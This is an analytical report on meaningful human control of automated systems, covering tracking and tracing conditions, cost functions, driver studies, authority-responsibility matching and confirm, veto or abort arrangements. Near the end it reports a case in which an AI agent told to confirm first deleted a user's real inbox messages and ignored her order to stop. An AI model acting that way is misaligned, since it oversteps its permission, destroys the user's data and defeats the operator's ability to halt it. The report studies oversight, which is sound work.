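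In Veluwenkamp's (2022) summary, responsiveness requires that the mechanism lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in need of help on the street may recognise the reason to go out but be unable to act on it.

A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. This requires her to believe, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for those effects. The requirement excludes people acting under brainwashing or manipulation. It doesn't excuse someone who deliberately settles an important matter by tossing a coin, since she chose to rely on the coin.

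Unlike control in the logics of ability, guidance control doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. Suppose a driver swerves left to avoid a cyclist, and a fault she knows nothing about would have turned the wheel left if she hadn't. She had no strategy for avoiding the left turn, but she still had guidance control over it because the process that produced it was sensitive to cyclists. Fischer and Ravizza consider other possible situations only to find out what the actual process is like.

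### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements apply to the system and the people around it.

The *tracking condition* requires that the system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and that people be able to demonstrate and verify this. The system must also respond to the relevant facts in its environment, since it cannot act on a reason to spare children if it cannot detect them.

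They explain "responsive" using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a televised tennis final to make coffee and, without realizing it, comes back to a broadcast of last year's final between the same players. The viewer sees Federer win and concludes that he is this year's champion. He is, but the viewer doesn't know it, because they would have believed it even if he had lost this year. Similarly, a machine-learning classifier may label every test photo of a wolf or a husky correctly just by checking for snow in the background. It fails the tracking condition because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

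The *tracing condition* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects.

The term "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people, so that responsibility for a pilot's accident may trace back to a designer. They also argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

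A landmine (not their example) can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose the officer who lays it knows what it does and accepts that she will have to answer for its victims. She wants to stop enemy soldiers and has every reason to spare children, but the mine explodes under either.

In the opposite case, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the tracing condition fails here, because no single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. If the weapon does respond correctly to every reason that matters in the operations where the commanders use it, it meets the tracking condition but still isn't under meaningful human control.

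A system can meet both conditions and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to her bad reasons and she understands what she is doing. They call the conditions necessary for meaningful human control but do not claim that together they are sufficient.

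The theory also doesn't require anyone to approve each strike or watch each vehicle. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane.

### Distal reasons and design properties

Many people's reasons may bear on a single action. In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. Suppose an automated car steers right. The driver's intention to leave the highway explains this, but so do her wish to get home, her plan to go to bed early and her ambition to do well at work. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. The most distal reasons may belong to people outside the car, such as legislators who want safe roads.

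The scale helps an engineer list whose reasons a system should respond to, but it doesn't settle conflicts between those reasons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a version in which no proximal reason may override a more distal one. This rule works if a driver steers towards another car, because safety is more distal than her intention to steer, so the automation takes back control. But if the rule is taken literally, her plan for an early night would also override her intention to slow down and look at the view.

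Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the theory into four properties that designers can aim for:

- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, a description of the situations in which it ought to operate, and stays within it.
- The people and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
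- A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Engineers already use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle can work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral domain, the conditions in which it *ought* to work. They illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can injure a person but is meant for nails. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot may be physically able to reverse through a crowded parking garage, but its moral domain could exclude doing so.

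The four properties came from brainstorming by engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, who grouped their ideas into themes. Nobody has proved that a system with all four meets the tracking and tracing conditions, or that a system lacking any of the four properties must fail to meet them.

### Whose reasons, and which kind?

Veluwenkamp criticises engineers who apply the theory for often writing as if a system should track people's intentions and plans. He distinguishes *motivating reasons*, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from *normative reasons*, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative reason.

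His argument depends on what guidance control is meant to explain. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy him, but he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. A theory that explains why the addict lacks control must therefore be about normative reasons, and so must the tracking condition if its plausibility comes from that theory.

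Kozlovski objects using the example of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons are against going, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that an adult's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason. I think that reply succeeds, but the engineer would still have to weigh the father's autonomy against the child's savings.

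Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns whose reasons the system should track. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, so a fact that is a reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer. On such a theory, checking that a car tracks the relevant reasons does not let us determine whether the operator or the designer is responsible for what it does, although several proponents of tracking want it to help settle this.

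He sees three possible solutions. Proponents could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. He prefers the third option, using only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

That option seems the best of the three, but it changes the verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon fails to track the normative reasons against attacking, so it is not under meaningful human control, yet the commander is plainly responsible. Meaningful human control would then no longer be necessary for responsibility. It would be a standard for good systems that includes a test of responsibility.

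Kozlovski's main argument is that even a complete list of the right reasons may not determine what to do. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Philosophers disagree about what a rational person does in this case. Some think the comparison is vague and the person may settle on one way of making it precise. Ruth Chang thinks the person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it.

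A machine in this position has no obvious way to choose. If it picks at random, its behaviour no longer depends on reasons. If it follows a rule for breaking ties, the choice may belong to a programmer who never considered the case. Kozlovski argues that restricting the system to normative reasons, to a moral domain or to a ranking by proximity doesn't remove the problem, and he leaves solutions to future work. One could reply that a system tracks reasons well enough if it always chooses an option they permit. That seems adequate for choosing between two safe routes, but less convincing for medical treatment, where a patient may have to choose between a longer life in pain and a shorter one without it, and the decision ought to be hers.

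### Tracking as a formula

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state part of the tracking condition semi-formally. Let *P* be "children are present at the target" and *M* the method that the military uses to find out. Using □→ for "if it were the case that …, then it would be the case that …", their two conditions are:

- *P* □→ *M* reports *P*
- ¬*P* □→ *M* does not report *P*

These conditions cover only detection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add, in words rather than a formula, that the system should change its behaviour if the relevant people's moral reasons changed.

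To cover behaviour as well, one can reconstruct the condition as a function, which none of these authors do. Write *r* for the situation's morally relevant features, *z* for its irrelevant ones, *f*(*r*, *z*) for what the system does, and *A*(*r*) for the set of actions that the reasons permit. The system tracks reasons if

*f*(*r*, *z*) ∈ *A*(*r*) for every *r* and *z* in its domain.

In other words, its behaviour must follow the relevant features and never go wrong because of the irrelevant ones. The wolf classifier fails because changing *z* from grass to snow changes its answer about a husky. *A*(*r*) may contain several actions, so the formula can represent Kozlovski's cases, though it doesn't determine which action to take.

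Real systems make errors, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold of reliability. Suppose a delivery robot stops for anyone behind it in daylight but cannot see in the dark, and one in 1,000 of its reversals takes place in the dark with a person behind it. The robot then acts correctly in 99.9% of reversals. But if half the people behind it when it reverses are there in the dark, it fails to stop for half of them. So the threshold should apply separately to each value of *r*, including "there is a person behind the robot".

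The reconstruction no longer guarantees that a machine responds to anything, because a robot that never leaves its depot passes the test if staying put is always permitted. Excluding that robot requires a duty to deliver, as with the drone operator who could always press stop. The formula also leaves out people. A machine with good values that nobody could ever change would pass, unless the modeller includes people's changing reasons in *r*.

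Engineers have a more familiar way to make a machine respond to several considerations, which is to give it a cost function to minimise. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, credit Calvert and Mecacci with a published quantitative formulation for vehicle control, based on the scale of proximal and distal reasons. A generic version, reconstructed here in the usual style of control engineering and not taken from their paper, is

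*J*(*b*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*b*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*b*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(*b*),

where *c*ᵢ(*b*) is how badly behaviour *b* does by reason *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that reason. The controller chooses the behaviour with the lowest total.

Suppose the robot can reverse at once or spend a minute checking behind it. The penalty is 1 for a minute's delay and 1,000 for an injury, and reversing without a check injures someone once in 2,000 times. Reversing at once has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the robot doesn't check. If the penalty for an injury is 10,000, the expected penalty is 5 and the robot checks. The formula usefully makes the trade-off explicit, but the robot's decision depends on an injury penalty that somebody has to choose.

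A cost function also makes every pair of options comparable, because it assigns each option a number. A lawyer's career would come out better than a clarinettist's, worse, or exactly equal. A cost function therefore cannot represent the cases that worry Kozlovski, in which none of these is true. A rule that safety always comes first is also hard to express, because a weighted sum can only approximate it with very large weights. Designers can instead impose safety as a constraint and minimise cost among the behaviours that satisfy it.

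### Tracing as a formula

In the language of strategies and knowledge, the tracing condition might become

∃*i* ∈ *H*: *K*ᵢ(*capabilities*) ∧ *K*ᵢ(*answerable*) ∧ ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩G ¬*harm*.

This means that some person *i* among the humans *H* involved knows what the system can do, knows that she will have to answer for it, and has a strategy that prevents the harm. The strategy must be uniform and simple enough for her to carry out. This formula is also a reconstruction.

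Its main advantage is that one person must meet all the requirements. A weaker formula would be true if someone knows the capabilities and someone, perhaps somebody else, knows that she is answerable. The programmers and commanders satisfy the weaker formula but not this one. The same is true of AI supply chains that split the relevant knowledge between developers and customers.

The strategy clause goes beyond the published condition, which only requires understanding, but it has some support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes. Kozlovski says that a company cannot achieve tracing by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as responsible, and that it must be technologically feasible for her to act on her responsibility. Without the clause, a company could satisfy the formula and still make an operator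 a moral crumple zone, by training her to understand the robot's limits, telling her that she is responsible, and giving her a stop button that works too late. However, the clause departs from guidance control, which doesn't require an ability to bring about a different outcome.

Other parts of the condition are harder to capture:

- "In a position to understand" is weaker than knowing. It covers a manager who could have read the test report but didn't, and *K*ᵢ would need a looser reading to include her.
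- In standard logics of knowledge, people know all the logical consequences of what they know. An engineer who knew the complete source code would count as knowing everything it could ever compute.
- Motivation and a sense of ownership disappear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a system may not be under meaningful human control if commanders, for lack of training or experience, don't feel that its actions are theirs.
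- The formula depends on when one evaluates it. An executive could nearly always have prevented the harm by refusing to deploy the system, so at that early moment her understanding of its dangers has to do most of the work.

Calvert also describes a way to quantify tracing, a *cascade model* for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score may help compare two designs, but someone must still decide what score is high enough.

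### What drivers report

Two studies by researchers at Delft test parts of the theory on drivers of partly automated cars. Suryana and colleagues reanalysed interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. An earlier project had interviewed 103 users recruited through social media, and 99 of the interviews were usable. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons.

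Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping lanes, their counts of passages are:

| The driver expressed | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| a feeling of safety | 41 | 13 |
| a feeling of being unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| trust | 22 | 2 |
| lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. In the 13 passages in the top right, some drivers felt safe because they could easily take over, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others believed the car drove better than they did.

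The association is probably weaker than it looks. To judge whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, the researchers used the same passages in which the driver expressed a feeling, and a driver who felt unsafe is likely to describe the car as doing something unwanted. They had no recordings of what the cars did. They also considered only the drivers' reasons, not those of pedestrians or regulators, and most of the drivers' reasons were what Veluwenkamp calls motivating reasons.

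George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, recorded behaviour as well as feelings. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car overtook slower vehicles at 50 km/h on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Participants could steer but not brake. Each drove once manually and eight times with automation. On every automated drive, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

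Half the automated drives used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation push on the steering wheel at the same time. The other half used *traded control*, in which the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to take over completely. After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Most of the statements were based on the four properties, but none covered the moral domain, which was the same in both modes.

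Drivers reacted faster to the failure with shared control than with traded control (by 1.33 standard deviations), applied less peak force and stayed further from a collision. They also took over more often. Four of the eight predicted differences between the modes held up. The comparison of reaction times needs some caution, because the researchers detected the driver's response by opposing forces on the wheel in shared control and by a transfer of authority in traded control.

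The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. The data confirmed one of 15 predicted links: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported *more* control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). With 15 tests, this second result could easily be chance, but the first would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

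If the reaction-time result is real, it is a problem for measuring control by asking people. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like control. They first considered complacency, since drivers who feel in control may relax and react late, but that doesn't fit their finding that shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. They treat all these results as preliminary because the sample was small and uniform.

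The results did not support the predictions that drivers would feel more responsible if they took over more often or strayed further from the automation's path. This matters for the tracing condition, which requires someone to realise that she is responsible. In written answers, one participant reported feeling less responsible under shared control when the wheel forced them into a move, and another reported the same under traded control when they were not steering.

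The confirmed link also calls for caution, because the simulated car followed a pre-recorded path with fixed settings and, as George and colleagues point out, never understood any driver. Participants felt understood when the path happened to suit them, so a car can get a high rating on that question without tracking any of the driver's reasons.

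## What happens when an operator's authority, ability and responsibility do not match?

A drone operator who has a stop button but cannot see the power line has the authority to prevent a crash, but can do so only by stopping every flight. Engineers have a simple rule against giving people more authority than ability, and it provides a quick test of whether a job is fair to the person doing it.

### The rule

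Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, restate a rule that dates from 2012, when Flemisch was working on highly automated cars. It relies on four terms:

- *Control* means influencing a situation enough that it develops the way the controlling agent prefers.
- *Ability* means having the skill and the means to perceive what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. The means include time and tools.
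- *Authority* is what an agent is allowed to do.
- *Responsibility* is a duty that someone assigns before the event, and for which the agent has to answer afterwards.

Authority comes in two kinds. *Control authority* is permission to carry out part of the control, such as steering. *Change authority* is permission to change who does what. For example, a driver may be allowed to switch the automation on and off, while the car may only suggest doing so.

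The rule is then

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for things they lack the authority or ability to do, and unwise to give them authority they cannot use. At the extreme, a machine has all the control and a person keeps all the responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues cite Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, as a violation of the rule that authority, ability and responsibility should match.

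Because ability includes perceiving the hazard, it covers part of the epistemic condition as well as the control condition.

### Drawing who controls what

The 2012 framework includes a diagram with a horizontal scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic control. Bars above the scale mark the divisions of work the person can handle, and bars below it mark those the machine can handle. In one example, the machine can do most of the work but needs the person to contribute at least 20% of the control. Smaller boxes mark the modes the designers permit, and arrows show who may change the mode. A solid arrow means an agent may make the change, and a dashed arrow means it may only propose it. The letter C marks who is supposed to be in control, and R marks how responsibility is divided. The machine's share of responsibility belongs to the people and organisations behind it.

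A European research project called HAVEit built cars with three modes: assisted, semi-automated and highly automated. Its diagrams for three situations come to this:

| Situation | Ability | Who may change the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | driver and car can each handle everything | the driver; the car may only suggest |
| Poor sensor data | the car cannot manage highly automated driving | the driver, between the two other modes |
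| Sudden emergency | the driver would react too late | the car may take over completely; the driver may take control back |

For a few seconds in the emergency, the driver has no useful ability, so under the rule she should have no authority or responsibility. The designers gave the car authority to take over but knowingly broke the rule by letting the driver override the car, because the law at the time required this. The override could do harm if a frightened driver grabbed the wheel during a correct manoeuvre. It also means she could be blamed for not intervening, even though she had no time to.

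The HAVEit car could also hand control back, either when conditions exceeded its limits or when it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. Returning control to a drowsy driver seems to go against the rule, but the designers did it because she was responsible for the car and they did not want her to fall asleep. The car withdrew only after a clear sign that she had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel. If no sign came, it stopped safely by itself. Without such a check, nobody may be steering, because the driver believes the car is in control while its software treats her as in control.

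### When one agent acts and another answers

Designers of air traffic systems call it an *authority-responsibility mismatch* when one agent performs a task and another is accountable for the result. The accountable agent then has to monitor the other, and a plan that lists only who performs which task omits this monitoring.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, estimated how much work these mismatches create. They simulated three aircraft, each with its own crew, approaching one runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They divided the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and dealing with unexpected situations, and assigned the blocks in five ways, ranging from the controller doing everything to the crews doing everything. They assigned responsibility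 in the same five ways, which gave 25 combinations. Whenever one agent performed an action for which another was responsible, the program added a monitoring action for the responsible agent. All the simulated agents acted instantly and without error, so any burden came from how the work and responsibility were assigned.

*Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) gives a fuller account, with runs in which one aircraft needs to land first. The number of primary actions was the same under every scheme, and only mismatches added monitoring actions. When the crews did everything and the controller answered for everything, or the reverse, there could be as many monitoring actions as primary ones, which doubles the total. This doubling assumes that the responsible agent checks every action. The timing of the monitoring is more informative because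 it would have been hard to work out in advance. In one run, the controller's periods of heavy monitoring began about 100, 180 and 480 seconds in.

Ijtsma and colleagues conclude that the total demand on an agent depends more on its responsibility than on its authority. Their counting rule doesn't support this on its own. An agent gets one unit of work for each action it either performs or answers for, so swapping the actions it performs with those it answers for would leave its total unchanged. The rule does support the narrower claim that delegating a task doesn't reduce the number of actions a responsible person must attend to. Suppose a controller answers for 100 actions and delegates 80 of them to crews. She now performs 20 and monitors 80, so her total is still 100, and the crews have 80 units of work of their own.

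These aviation studies define "authority" differently from Flemisch. For Ijtsma and colleagues, an agent has authority over a task if it is the one required to perform it, whereas for Flemisch authority is permission. A controller who answers for a descent that the crew flies therefore has a mismatch in the aviation sense, but she still satisfies Flemisch's rule if she may order a correction and can do so in time. Supervisory control always involves a mismatch in the aviation sense, because the machine acts and the operator answers for at least part of the result, but that alone doesn't make it unfair.

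Bhattacharyya points out that designers may create a mismatch on purpose, so that a second agent can catch the first one's errors. This job is hard because failures are rare and come at unpredictable times, so the second agent has to keep watching, and people are generally not good at passive monitoring. She also needs the same information as the agent she is checking, or something equivalent, and often has to decide quickly whether to intervene.

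Removing every mismatch can create other problems. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) lists mismatches as one of eight measurable problems, alongside workload and interruptions by the automation, and warns that improving one measure may worsen another. In Bhattacharyya's simulation, for instance, air and ground need to exchange the least information when one side does all the work and is responsible for it, but that side then has the entire workload.

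Raising the level of automation doesn't shift authority and responsibility together either. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) assigns both at each level of the ten-level scale of automation. At level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human, the paper gives the computer all the authority. At level 8, which is supposed to be more automated, the human regains a little authority because she can ask to be informed.

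Their reading of partly automated driving is more debatable. They assign responsibility for steering and speed to the system once the driver switches it on, but the standard they are interpreting requires the driver to supervise and to intervene whenever necessary for safety. Under Flemisch's rule, the driver can share responsibility for a steering error only if she was able to notice and correct it.

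### When the machine takes over without asking

Authority can also pass between person and machine while the system is running. A transfer is *machine-initiated* if the machine makes it without the person's consent. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use a probabilistic analysis to argue that some machine-initiated transfers are indispensable.

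Their first case is a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The computer can either warn her or brake by itself. Let *d* be the probability that it recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it correctly detects that she isn't braking, and *w* the probability that she responds properly to a warning. If the two kinds of recognition fail independently, the chance of avoiding the accident is

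- *d* × *n* × *w* with a warning;
- *d* × *n* with automatic braking.

Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because *w* is at most 1.

The computer may also detect danger where there is none, with probability *f*. It then intervenes if the driver isn't braking, so the probability of a wrong intervention is *f* × *n*, whether the computer warns her or brakes for her. A false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while false braking may get her hit from behind. Waiting for more evidence would reduce *f*, but it would leave a warned driver less time to react, so waiting favours automatic braking.

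Inagaki and Sheridan don't combine these results into one total, which would require knowing how often danger occurs. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million moments when the driver isn't braking are dangerous, and let *d* = 0.95, *n* = 0.99, *w* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.001. Over a million such moments, warnings prevent about 66 accidents and automatic braking about 94, but automatic braking also stops the car wrongly about 990 times. Ignoring any harm from false warnings, automatic braking does less harm overall if fewer than about one in 35 false stops leads to an equally bad collision. The case for taking authority from the driver therefore depends on the sensors and the traffic as well as on the driver's slowness.

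In the second case the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn her, make the steering wheel stiffer (*soft protection*) or ignore her steering for a while (*hard protection*). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because soft protection works only if she gives up the manoeuvre. But when the computer is wrong, hard protection stops her from making a safe lane change, while soft protection lets her overcome the resistance and complete it.

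In Inagaki and Sheridan's simulator experiments, the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though hard protection prevented accidents better than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

This conflicts with a common principle of human-centred design, that the human must have final authority over the automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as amended to 2006, similarly requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", which, taken literally, would rule out automatic braking.

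The principle makes sense when the driver can use her authority, because someone responsible for safety needs the power to secure it. If she cannot react in time, final authority gives her no control and may lead to her death. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to blame a person who had almost no time to act merely because she held all the authority.

The principle still holds in a weaker form, in which the person keeps final authority wherever she can use it. Soft protection fits this version, since a driver who sees that the lane is clear can overrule the machine. Hard protection fits only if she has no realistic chance of being right when the machine is wrong. If hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre and somebody is hurt as a result, the rule implies that the driver isn't responsible, because she had no authority to avoid the harm. The people who designed or deployed the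 protection would have to answer for that harm.

### What the rule leaves open

The inequality compares a duty, a permission and a capacity, which have no common unit. The 2012 diagrams put all three on a percentage scale, but it is unclear what 20% of the control of a car, or of the responsibility for it, would be. Courts divide damages by percentage after an accident. Before an accident, responsibility is usually divided in words. The developers are responsible for making the machine behave correctly by current standards, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes.

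One way around the problem is to compare lists of tasks instead of amounts. Every task that a person answers for should be among those she is allowed to do, and every task that she is allowed to do should be among those she can do:

*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*,

where *B* is the set of tasks within her ability. This version is a reconstruction, and it needs no common unit. It does need a cut-off, because ability comes in degrees. If an operator manages to stop a robot in time on 60% of occasions, someone must decide whether "stopping the robot" belongs in *B*. The lists must also contain combinations of tasks. An operator may be able to watch any one of ten robots without being able to watch all ten, and Bhattacharyya accordingly requires that agents be capable of their whole set of tasks at once.

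The rule is also hard to apply over time, because an operator can lose the ability to act within a second, while an employer assigns responsibility for a whole shift. If the rule applies at every moment, it excuses a driver who is too drunk to react. An analyst therefore has to look back to an earlier choice, as the tracing condition requires.

Finally, the rule sets only an upper limit on responsibility. A delivery company could satisfy it by declaring that its remote operators are responsible for nothing, without accepting any responsibility itself. The 2012 framework also assigns more responsibility to whoever had more control or, if that was a machine, to the people behind it. This prevents the company from avoiding responsibility, but it requires a way to measure how much control each party had.

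## Does it matter whether the operator must confirm, may veto or can only abort?

An operator's authority over a machine's action usually takes one of three forms. She must *confirm* the action before it starts, may *veto* it before a deadline, or can only *abort* it once it is running. The biggest difference is that if she does nothing, the action never starts under the first form but goes ahead under the other two.

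### The levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the ten-level scale of automation in 1978. The first two columns below paraphrase the version in Cummings (2014), *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* This report adds the last column.

| Level | What the computer does | Operator's power over the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help | decides and acts herself |
| 2 | lists all the options | decides and acts herself |
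| 3 | narrows the options to a few | decides and acts herself |
| 4 | suggests one option | decides and acts herself |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if she approves | confirm |
| 6 | gives her a limited time to object, then acts | veto |
| 7 | acts, then always informs her | abort, if the action is still running |
| 8 | acts, and informs her if she asks | abort, if she asks in time |
| 9 | acts, and informs her if it decides to | abort, if it informs her in time |
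| 10 | acts and ignores her | none |

The scale has no separate level for aborting because it mainly describes who makes the decision, and from level 7 upwards the computer has already made it. Whether the operator can still abort depends on how long the action takes and whether a stop command exists. A 20-minute drone flight leaves time to abort, while an email cannot be stopped once sent. Cummings notes that critics fault such scales for dividing work between human and computer instead of describing how they collaborate, and that nobody intended the scales as rigid design criteria.

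### Three decision trees

Suppose an AI agent that tidies a mailbox has wrongly listed 1,000 needed messages for permanent deletion. It deletes ten per second, and the operator takes 20 seconds to notice and stop it. (The numbers are invented.)

```
Confirm: the agent asks for approval
  ├─ she approves ................... 1,000 messages lost
  └─ she refuses or does nothing .... none lost

Veto: the agent gives a deadline
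  ├─ she objects in time ............ none lost
  └─ she does nothing ............... 1,000 messages lost

Abort: the agent starts deleting
  ├─ she stops it after 20 seconds .. 200 messages lost
  └─ she does nothing ............... 1,000 messages lost
```

If the operator must confirm, she can prevent the loss by refusing, and if she may veto, she can prevent it by objecting, provided the deadline leaves her enough time. If she can only abort, she cannot save every message, but she can limit the loss to 200. In the notation of strategic ability, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬(*any message lost*) is false, but ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬(*more than 200 lost*) is true. If she does nothing, 800 messages are lost that she could have saved. Responsibility for the first 200 falls to the deployer, who could have had the agent move messages to a recoverable folder first. An investigator who treats the loss as a single event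 will therefore blame the operator for too much or too little.

These verdicts assume that she can tell a bad list from a good one. If she can't, she is in the same position as the drone operator who could not see the power line, whether she must confirm, may veto or can only abort.

In practice, confirmation and veto differ because operators miss some requests. Suppose an operator attends to 90% of requests in time and judges 95% of those correctly. If she must confirm, 4.5% of harmful actions go ahead, all because she wrongly approved them. If she may veto, 14.5% go ahead, because the 10% she misses also run. But the veto lets through 95.5% of useful actions, compared with 85.5% under confirmation. The better arrangement therefore depends on how common and how serious the harmful actions are. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes setting the level of autonomy according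 to an action's consequences, reversibility and urgency, among other criteria, while people keep the authority to call a halt as a last resort.

### Acts and omissions

Harm follows from an operator's act when she confirms a harmful action, but from her omission when she fails to veto or abort one.

The difference between confirming and vetoing has little effect in the formal models. A strategy can prescribe "do nothing" as an action, and the confirm and veto trees have the same shape with the labels swapped. If nothing else can stop the deletion, an operator who stays silent until the veto deadline forces it just as she would by approving it, so either choice makes her actively responsible in De Giacomo and colleagues' sense. Any reason to blame the silent operator less must therefore come from outside the model.

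The difference between confirming and vetoing matters partly because most people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. If it were not, we would be as responsible for every harm we could have prevented as for those we caused. A veto also demands more of the operator, because she can avoid approving a bad action by doing nothing, but to veto one she must be watching at the right moment. Approval is also some evidence that she saw the request, while silence may mean that she was looking at another screen.

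The philosopher James Rachels argued the other side in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. An operator's failure to act also differs from a bystander's, because intervening is her job. A programmer can turn a confirmation into a veto by changing one setting, and it would be strange if that change made the operator less blameworthy for ignoring a danger she had plainly seen.

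If an operator saw the danger and had time to act, Rachels's view seems right, and the operator is about equally to blame whether she approved the action or let the deadline pass. The difference between approving and staying silent matters more when nobody knows what she saw. Silence alone doesn't show that she met the epistemic condition, and a job that requires unbroken attention may be impossible to do well. The deployer shares responsibility for choosing an arrangement in which inattention leads to harm.

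### When the power is empty

An operator can hold any of these powers on paper and still be unable to use it.

If the operator's employer docks her pay for every delivery she rejects, refusing is still a strategy in the model and still prevents the crash, but she lacks the "reasonable opportunity to have done otherwise" that Braham and van Hees require. An analyst can model this pressure by adding her pay to the outcomes, but must then judge how large a loss she should have accepted.

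Requiring confirmation protects people only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a drone with a failing battery needs the operator's approval to land, and will fall on a crowd if she doesn't respond. She must then act to prevent harm, as she would with a veto.

The arrangement may also offer no alternative. If refusing the machine's proposal leads to the same crash as accepting it, her approval changes nothing.

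Sometimes nothing enforces the operator's power to confirm or abort. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. This requirement was only an instruction to the agent, which started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Her attempt to abort by telling it to stop also failed.

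### The "Don't blame me" experiment

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how the number of alternatives affects people's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. After 30 seconds a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

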